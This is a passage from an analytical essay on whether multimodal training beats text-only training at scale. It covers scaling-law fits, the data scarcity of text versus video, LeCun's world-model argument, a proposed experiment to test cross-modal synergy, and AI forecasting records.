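
A version of this model trained on 15 billion tokens chose the right ending for spoken stories 66.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Cuervo and Marxer's speech-only model. On an easier version of the test, the scores were 88.3% and 78.0%. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original text model. That is reasonable for a developer who can download one for free, but it makes the method look much more efficient than it would be if the text model had to be trained too.

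Whether this benefit grows depends on the measure. Adding text to the training data improved speech models' understanding of spoken stories after about 720 million tokens, and the advantage over speech-only training seemed to grow from there. Starting from a text model instead of random parameters lowered the loss, but this advantage shrank as training continued. Maimon and colleagues warn that their results are hard to extrapolate to larger training budgets.

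Manakul and colleagues give reason to take that warning seriously. They compared 1.7-billion-parameter models that started from a text model with ones trained from scratch. They trained on 500 billion tokens, many times more than Maimon and colleagues used.

| Test | Started from a text model | Started from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in transcribing speech (lower is better) | 17.3% | 7.0% |
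| Telling written words from invented ones | 79.2% | 74.7% |
| Commonsense questions in text | 47.1% | 44.5% |

The two models understood speech about equally well. So starting from a text model still helped with text after 500 billion tokens, but it gave no lasting advantage on speech and may have interfered with learning to transcribe. The runs that started from text models also had sudden jumps in loss, and Manakul and colleagues trained each version only once, so better settings might have changed the result. The two studies are compatible if the benefit of starting from text fades with more speech data, although they also used different tokenizers.

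There is less evidence that speech helps text. After Maimon and colleagues trained their text models on speech, most scored lower on written stories. With equal compute, the score on the harder test fell from 71.8% to 66.9% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 73.9% to 65.5% for the 3 billion model, and from 75.1% to 72.9% for the 7.6 billion model. The largest model's score fell least, but it had also trained on about a fifth as many tokens as the smallest model, so its size may not be the reason. The direction matches the results for images, which also gain more from text than text gains from them.

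### General video helped a model predict the effects of movement

Robot actions are a harder test of whether the pattern generalises, because they differ more from text than speech does. Tong and colleagues studied navigation by training a model to predict a robot's next camera view from four frames and a movement written as numbers in ordinary text. To plan a route, the model predicted the results of many possible sequences of movements and picked the one whose final view was closest to a picture of the goal. They then measured how far the planned route was from the correct one.

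Adding 50 billion tokens of navigation data to an initial 50 billion reduced the error moderately. Adding the same amount of ordinary video without actions reduced it most, and even text or captioned images helped more than extra navigation data.

In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. A share of 1%, or 2 billion tokens, was enough for competitive performance, and larger shares added very little. The model therefore seems to learn mostly from general data how a scene changes as a camera moves, and to need navigation data mainly to learn what the movement commands mean.

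This is encouraging for people who expect multimodal training to help robots, since robot data is scarce and video is plentiful. It also resembles their result for questions about images, where adding general data helped more than adding questions.

But predicting the view after a robot rolls forward is close to predicting the next frame of a video. Picking up a cup requires information about force and contact that video mostly lacks, so video might help less with that task. Tong and colleagues also didn't vary model size in this test, so it shows transfer to a new kind of data but not whether that transfer grows with scale.

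### Small errors can move the competition barrier tenfold

Extrapolating to larger models is also uncertain, even when the modalities stay the same, because the predicted size at which synergy begins depends heavily on the maximum benefit, C. In the earlier illustration of the 2023 law, C was 0.10 nats and synergy began at about 10 billion parameters. If C were 0.05 nats, synergy would begin at about 100 billion.

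This is because the barrier is proportional to (1/C)^(1/a). With a = 0.3, as in the example, halving C multiplies the barrier by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. The next table varies both C and a, with interference fixed at 0.40 nats for a model with 100 million parameters.

| Exponent | Barrier if C = 0.05 | Barrier if C = 0.10 | Barrier if C = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 trillion | 102 billion | 3.2 billion |
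| 0.3 | 102 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| 0.4 | 18 billion | 3.2 billion | 570 million |

Errors of this size are realistic. Researchers can estimate C, like E, only by extrapolation. When Khandelwal and colleagues left out one model size at a time and refitted their law, their estimate of E for text had a standard deviation of 0.13 nats. Some of that error would cancel in a direct comparison between a joint model and specialists, but an estimate of a 0.10-nat effect could easily be off by half.

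A change in slope just beyond the fitted range would be even harder to detect. Khandelwal and colleagues' survey of earlier work mentions *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, in which Ethan Caballero and colleagues smoothly joined several power laws so that the slope can change. Suppose the exponent in the example with C = 0.10 drops from 0.3 to 0.1 at 6.7 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in the 2023 fit. The barrier would then rise from 10 billion to 23 billion parameters, but the size needed for half the maximum benefit would rise from 100 billion to 24 trillion.

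A test near the barrier could miss this change. A crossing at 23 billion parameters would probably have counted as a success for the 2023 law, but a forecast for trillion-parameter models based on that success would have been badly wrong.

### Fitted coefficients can change as larger models enter the fit

Khandelwal and colleagues report that as they added larger models, their coefficients changed modestly for text but dramatically for audio. The next table gives the size exponent for audio and its transfer and capacity coefficients, where negative numbers again mean interference.

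| Largest model in the fit | Size exponent for audio | Transfer from text to audio | Capacity for audio | Worst audio error on the 8.3-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 4.25 | −1.58 | −0.81 | 8.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 1.42 | −1.09 | −1.34 | 6.9% |
| 2.9 billion | 0.57 | −0.33 | −2.11 | 4.1% |
| 4.9 billion | 0.28 | −0.30 | −1.72 | 2.0% |
| 8.3 billion | 0.32 | −0.10 | −1.87 | – |

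Making a model ten times larger would almost eliminate the size term if the exponent were 4.25, but would only cut it by about half if the exponent were 0.28. The first row's exponent is unsurprising because that fit used only two model sizes, which can't determine the shape of a curve. But the exponent was still falling quickly at 2.9 billion parameters, when the fit included four sizes.

Adding larger models to the fits mostly shifted the harm that text does to audio from the transfer coefficient to the capacity coefficient, which became more negative. The transfer column alone therefore looks like interference disappearing with scale, and someone who plotted only those numbers might forecast that text will soon start to help audio.

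The effects of audio on the other modalities are even less certain. The main fit gives a small positive transfer from audio to text, +0.15. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law to random subsets of 90% of the runs, the transfer averaged +0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.29, and they sensibly treat it as absent.

### Planning a 120-billion-parameter model

To show how a developer might use the law, Khandelwal and colleagues worked out a mixture for an MoE model with 120 billion parameters (29 billion active) and 15 trillion training tokens. They assumed the developer has 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and 500 billion audio tokens. They weighted the three modalities equally and got a mixture of 9.7 trillion text tokens, 2.6 passes through the image data and 5.3 passes through the audio data.

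The planned model would have about 10 times the parameters of the largest model used to test the law, train on about 75 times the tokens, and take roughly 570 times the compute. The experiments on repetition used only 5 billion different tokens of images or audio, so the plan also depends on repetition having the same effect with a dataset 100 or 200 times larger.

Some of the advice looks odd. The developer would leave more than 5 trillion text tokens unused while training on the same audio five times, even though a fifth pass is worth only 14% as much as the first under the fitted law. This happens partly because the plan treats a nat of audio loss as equal to a nat of text loss. Losses in different modalities aren't comparable, so changing the audio tokenizer could change the recommended amount of text, even with the same recordings.

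The mixture might still be reasonable, and Khandelwal and colleagues present it only as an illustration. They leave to future work any tests with far more than 10 billion active parameters or more than a trillion tokens. A developer could use the recommendation to choose which mixtures to try first in smaller runs, but shouldn't base a large training run on it.

### Short extrapolations often work

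The case for extrapolation is that it has worked repeatedly. The law from Khandelwal and colleagues predicted eight of nine losses in new runs to within 2.6%. The 2023 law and Li and colleagues' law for benchmark scores also passed tests on models 4.5 and nine times larger, respectively, than any used to fit them. These results would be unlikely if the formulas only described past runs.

These successes justify using the laws to plan the next model. They are weaker evidence about the benefit of joint training, because most of a model's loss doesn't depend on other modalities. A 2.6% error in a text loss of about 2.5 nats is 0.065 nats, which is larger than most of the effects of images on text that researchers have measured. A law could therefore predict the total loss well and still be wrong about whether joint training helps or hurts.

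Khandelwal and colleagues fitted several versions of the law to the five smallest model sizes and predicted the results of the largest. The full law's worst error was 2.46%, while a version without any transfer between modalities had a worst error of 2.22%. When fitted to only the two smallest sizes, the full law did better, at 8.3% against 10.6%. Accurate predictions of loss are therefore weak evidence for the transfer terms, which matter most for a forecast about multimodal learning.

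Longer extrapolations have a worse record even for total loss. Manakul and colleagues fitted the standard scaling law to training runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, then trained four models with up to 43 times as much compute. All four had lower losses than the law predicted. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the law gives a loss of 3.26 nats, only 0.09 above its estimated minimum. A forecaster who trusted that minimum would have concluded that audio models had almost stopped improving.

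A simpler curve through the best models at each budget instead predicted losses that were too low. That is less of a failure because the final models trained on much more data than is efficient for their size. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the exponents may improve at larger scales or that the true minimum is lower than their smaller runs implied.

Researchers still dispute the details of scaling trends for text alone, even with hundreds of training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. Manakul and colleagues cite a 2024 replication by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that this estimate came from a poor fit and that the best ratio falls as compute grows. For audio, Manakul and colleagues project that the best ratio rises from 13 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ operations to 58 at 10²³. Joint training adds several more coefficients,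 usually estimated from fewer runs each.

### Checks for a forecaster

Several simple checks can show how far to trust a forecast based on these laws.

- Divide the model size in the forecast by the size of the largest model that tested the law, then do the same for data. The successful predictions above reached at most nine times beyond the models in the fit. A forecast that reaches 100 times further needs a wide range, even if the curve fits perfectly.
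- Convert the predicted benefit and the law's typical error into the same unit. If images should lower text loss by 0.02 nats and the law is usually off by 0.05, the prediction doesn't establish that images help.
- Refit the law without its largest models. A coefficient that keeps drifting in one direction will probably drift further, and one that changes sign shouldn't drive the forecast. When two coefficients describe the same kind of harm, look at their combined effect.
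- Fit at least one other formula with a different limit, such as a benefit that fades instead of levelling off. If both fit the data about equally well, the difference between their predictions is part of the uncertainty.
- Before borrowing an exponent from another study, check that both studies used similar tokenizers, measured loss on the same task and counted parameters in the same way.
- For a new modality, run a small joint experiment with a unimodal baseline at two or more model sizes. Even a rough measurement of how touch data affects text is better than assuming that touch will behave like images.

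## What evidence would show that multimodal learning will become dominant?

"Multimodal learning will become dominant" could mean any of the four claims in the table below. One has largely come true, since leading systems already handle images. The claim about reasoning has the least support, and it depends most on how much joint training helps at scale.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Late 2026 |
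|---|---|---|---|
| Most leading systems will handle several modalities | Most top general-purpose models accept images, sound or video | Developers drop these inputs to save money | True for images |
| Most training data or compute will be non-text | Developers publish compute by modality, and text gets less than half | Text and code keep most of the compute | Unknown, but public signs favour text |
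| Non-text data will improve reasoning more than the same spending on text | A joint model beats a text-only model whose developer spent as much on better text | The text-only model wins, and by more at larger budgets | Little support |
| Unified models will beat specialists | One model wins in every modality with no more compute than the specialists used in total | Specialists stay ahead at equal compute | Close to a draw in small tests |

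### Products can be multimodal without any synergy

Few people now doubt that multimodal products will succeed. Madaan and colleagues could give images to both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the research group Epoch AI notes in *AI in 2030* that developers increasingly train general-purpose models on images, video and audio.

But we can learn almost nothing about joint training from this, because a developer can attach an image encoder to a finished language model or let the language model call a separate image generator. According to Reka's *Rho-1* (2026), which announces a unified model, most AI systems today delegate work to specialized models in this way. It would be more informative to know how many leading models were trained on all their modalities from the start, and whether their developers had compared that with late fusion.

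### Most training is probably still on text

Whether most of a dataset is non-text depends on how one converts non-text data into tokens. In a dataset of 15 trillion text tokens and 20 billion images, images make up 58% of the total if each becomes 1,024 tokens, as in Aghajanyan and colleagues' models. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that each image is worth 22 text tokens, which would reduce the images' share to 3%.

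Compute is a better measure, because it is what the developer pays for. The total should include compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right. Epoch AI cites reports that training after pretraining could soon use as much compute as pretraining. If that happened and all the later training were on text, non-text data would account for at most half of total training compute, even if pretraining used no text. If pretraining compute were split evenly between text and non-text data, the non-text share of the total would be a quarter.

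Outsiders can rarely check these shares. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading models, have no estimate of training compute. The mixture of modalities is harder to estimate than the total compute. Epoch AI estimated that images made up 10–40% of the training data for the multimodal models of 2024. It also noted that developers could expand the supply of data significantly only by using far more multimodal data than text.

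Even large video models use little compute compared with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sand.ai's *MAGI-2* (2026) describes a video generator that the company released in November 2026. It has 480 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its pretraining took about 7 × 10²³ operations, by the usual approximation of 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Our World in Data estimates 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-6 Astra, about 1,400 times as many.

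Training general-purpose models to generate images could make visual data the majority of their training data. Tong and colleagues calculate that a dense model with a trillion parameters would need more visual data and compute than developers now use for language pretraining. That majority would reflect how much data image generation needs, so it would not measure how much images help with text.

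### How much text and video is left?

Tong and colleagues argue for training on visual data because text is a lossy description of the world and, more practically, because high-quality text is close to running out.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that language models would first use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI used the same range in its later projections and considered it plausible that developers would exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. The publication list in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* suggests that its work since April 2026 has mostly been about chips, data centres and spending, so these older figures are still the ones to use.

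The full version of *Will we run out of data?* also estimates the raw stocks, before any allowance for quality or repetition.

| Data on the web | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 |
| Text on the indexed web | 510 |
| Text on the whole web | 3,100 |
| Images | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 |

Images and video together amount to about three times the text on the indexed web, but the estimate for video is very rough. It is based on about 30 tokens per second, which implies 45 trillion seconds of video. Elsewhere, Epoch AI assumes 10 trillion seconds at 22 tokens per second, which gives about 220 trillion tokens, a sixth as many. Its projections for 2030 are higher still, with multimodal data increasing the public stock of data tenfold or more.

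Token counts also don't measure usefulness. If a visual token is worth 0.1 text tokens, the 1,650 trillion visual tokens in the table are worth 165 trillion text tokens, and the lower estimate for images and video, about 400 trillion, is worth about 40 trillion. An exchange rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tokenizer. At a rate of 0.1, a picture is worth about 102 text tokens if the tokenizer splits it into 1,024 tokens, but about 2 if it splits it into 22.

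Researchers have already pushed back one prediction of when text will run out. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected language models to use up high-quality text by 2024. In 2024, they moved the date to 2028, partly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm.

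### Scarcity can favour images even if synergy never grows

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion text tokens and adds 10 trillion visual tokens at an exchange rate of 0.1, which is equivalent to adding 1 trillion text tokens. With b = 0.34, the data term falls by 1 − (15/16)^0.34, or about 2%. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the data term at 15 trillion tokens is only about 0.08 nats, so the loss falls by less than 0.002 nats. For a model of the same size, the extra tokens raise training compute by two thirds.

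| Text tokens that each visual token is worth | Equivalent text (trillions) | Change in the data term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | −9% |
| 0.1 | 16 | −2% |
| 0 | 15 | None |
| −0.1 | 14 | +2% |
| −0.3 | 12 | +8% |

If the rate is negative, the developer uses the extra compute and gets a model that is worse at text. The transfer coefficient that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted implies a rate of about −0.3 for this mixture.

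Images can still be worth training on at a rate of 0.1 new text tokens per image token if a developer has no new text left. If we assume for simplicity that each pass over the same text is worth half as much as the one before, a repeated token is worth 0.5 new tokens on the second pass, 0.25 on the third and 0.125 on the fourth. Repeating text is therefore a better use of compute than images through the fourth pass. Images are better from the fifth pass on, when a repeated token is worth about 0.06 new tokens or less.

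If developers run out of text, they could start using much more video. The share of visual data in training would then climb quickly, even though each visual token would be worth exactly what it was before. The joint model's advantage in nats might even be shrinking. So an increase in the use of video wouldn't by itself be evidence that synergy grows with scale.

The scarcity of text is an equally good argument for anything else that can replace new text. For example, Villalobos and colleagues point out that developers can enlarge their models without adding data, which could deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before leveling off.

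Developers can also train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year, over twice the size of the largest training datasets then known. Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating a good synthetic dataset would take as much compute as training on it. Generating and training on a synthetic token would then take twice as much compute as training on a visual one. If a visual token is worth 0.1 ordinary text tokens, synthetic data would be the better use of compute if a synthetic token were worth more than 0.2. But models trained on too much of their own output may stagnate or get worse.

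Epoch AI expects developers to use much more multimodal data in the near term. It is unsure whether they will continue, because the data would have to improve valuable abilities enough to justify the compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* raises another possibility, that AI systems will design learning algorithms that need far fewer examples.

### Better text is a strong competitor

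To show that spending on images or video improves reasoning more than spending on text, a joint model would have to beat the best text-only model that the same budget could produce. Text datasets have improved a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public datasets with model recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Measured by ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

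By contrast, multimodal data saved Wu and colleagues at most 10% of text compute, and total compute still rose by 17%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Patel and Han measured six years of progress on benchmarks, while Wu and colleagues measured how one change to the data affected the loss. But they suggest that a developer who wants better reasoning should probably improve the text first.

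The most striking recent AI progress has been in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that month, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd names four drivers of AI progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. None is specifically multimodal, although pretraining can include images.

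Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason using only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while practicing on them.

If the models behind these advances learned mainly from text and code, the advances are strong evidence that abstract reasoning doesn't require visual experience. But nobody outside the companies can confirm what data the models learned from. Many leading models accept images, so images may have contributed. A developer could test whether they did by training a text-only version of one of these models and giving it the same reinforcement learning.

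Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about physical tasks, where checking an answer may require a robot or a realistic simulator. Non-text data is more likely to have an advantage on physical tasks, or on spatial problems such as the written mazes that Wu and colleagues' joint models handled better.

### LeCun's case concerns the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of computer vision who chairs the startup AMI Labs, makes a stronger claim for visual data. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet totals about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and argues that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through sight. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he concludes, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training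 on text."

The comparison depends heavily on counting raw bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so 10¹⁴ bytes works out to about 1.7 million bytes per second, much of it repetitive. At 22 tokens per second, the rate Epoch AI assumes for video, those hours come to only 1.3 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token text dataset. Neither count measures how much a learner can use. Children may also have a better learning algorithm, in which case adding video to today's models wouldn't close the gap.

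LeCun's argument about prediction is more persuasive. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he conceded that language models excel at tasks with predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics, but argued that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

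LeCun proposes building world models instead of adding video to language models, which he considers close to a dead end, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). World models predict the state of the world after a possible action so that a system can plan. They would learn from images, video, audio and other noisy data. If AMI Labs succeeds, non-text training could become dominant while unified models that grew out of language models lose.

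The clearest support for LeCun's view would be a robot with a world model that could do household jobs in unfamiliar homes when robots built on language models could not. LeCun helped supervise the study by Tong and colleagues, so its optimistic conclusions about visual data aren't independent of his public statements.

### Unified models may win on convenience

Reka trained Rho-1, which has 19 billion parameters, from scratch to understand and generate text, images and video and to control robots. In its demonstration, a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse, has the model turn it into a video, adds a snowstorm and then asks what changed. Reka argues that in a pipeline of specialist models, every handoff adds delay and each model receives only a narrow request instead of the full context.

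These are good reasons to want a unified model, but they would hold even if the modalities didn't help each other during training. A unified model that was slightly worse at everything could still become dominant because it was faster and kept track of the conversation. Rho-1 is also only partly merged. Reka's diagram shows separate streams for understanding and generation, connected by shared attention, which resembles the partly shared layouts that worked best in the Meta and Oxford researchers' experiments.

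It isn't always clear what counts as a specialist. *MAGI-2* describes a model that generates only video and sound, but processes text, video and audio tokens in one sequence. If this model made better videos than Rho-1, one multimodal model would have beaten another. A fair test would train the unified model and the specialists on the same data for each task, with the same total compute.

Tong and colleagues came closest to running this test and found nearly a tie, but they used at most 10²¹ operations. MAGI-2 used several hundred times as many, so we can learn little from their comparison about the specialists that unified models now have to beat.

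### A decisive experiment

No existing study can settle whether non-text data becomes more useful for reasoning as models grow, but a large developer could afford an experiment that would.

At each compute budget, researchers would train some models on text alone and others on text and images together. The text-only models could use their compute on anything that improves them, including repeated or synthetic text, as a real developer could. To isolate the effect of the images, researchers would train a third set of models on the same captions and illustrated web pages with the images removed. All the models would then get the same reinforcement learning, to test whether it erases the difference between them.

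The fitted law should let the exchange rate r change with model size:

D_effective = D_text + r(N) × D_other, with r(N) = r₀ + r₁ × log₁₀N

Each non-text token replaces more text in a larger model if r₁ is positive, the same amount if it is zero, and less if it is negative. The exchange rate r could also depend on the amount of text, which would test whether images become redundant as text increases. A straight line like this can't hold at every scale, but unlike most of the published laws, it allows the exchange rate to either rise or fall with scale.

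The experiment needs repeated runs because the effects are small. If the losses of otherwise identical runs varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats (a value chosen for illustration), detecting a difference of 0.005 nats would take about eight runs of each kind. Researchers would also need to test several pairs, such as text with images, text with video and text with speech, using at least two tokenizers for each. Otherwise a result might apply to only one pair or one tokenizer.

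Pretraining those six combinations and the two sets of models without pictures, with runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations each, would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Four joint and four text-only runs at 10²⁴ would add 8 × 10²⁴. Together, the runs would use less than 2% of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

The tests should include text-only problems in mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning, as well as questions that require two modalities. Researchers should also repeat the two-modality questions with wrong images or recordings, as Madaan and colleagues did.

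Before starting the runs at 10²⁴, the researchers should publish the gap that each competing formula predicts and check that the predictions differ by more than the noise. The 2023 law was tested at 30 billion parameters, a size at which it predicted almost no gap. If r rose with model size for most pairs and with both tokenizers, and the joint models beat the text-only ones by about the predicted amount, that would be strong evidence that the benefit grows. If r stayed positive but constant, the main argument for multimodal data would be scarcity.

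### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

Doubting that images improve reasoning isn't a reason to expect slow progress in AI. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

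Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thought such benchmarks might be solved as early as 2027, which was also a little late.

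Someone could have correctly predicted that text would run out but wrongly predicted that progress would slow as a result, because developers found other ways to improve their models. Similarly, interference between text and images might slow one approach without slowing the field. Rapid progress also does not show that multimodal training caused it.

The leaders of AI companies were the main exception to the pattern, as they were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. It seems reasonable to allow for a similar delay when a developer of unified models predicts that these models will soon replace specialist ones.
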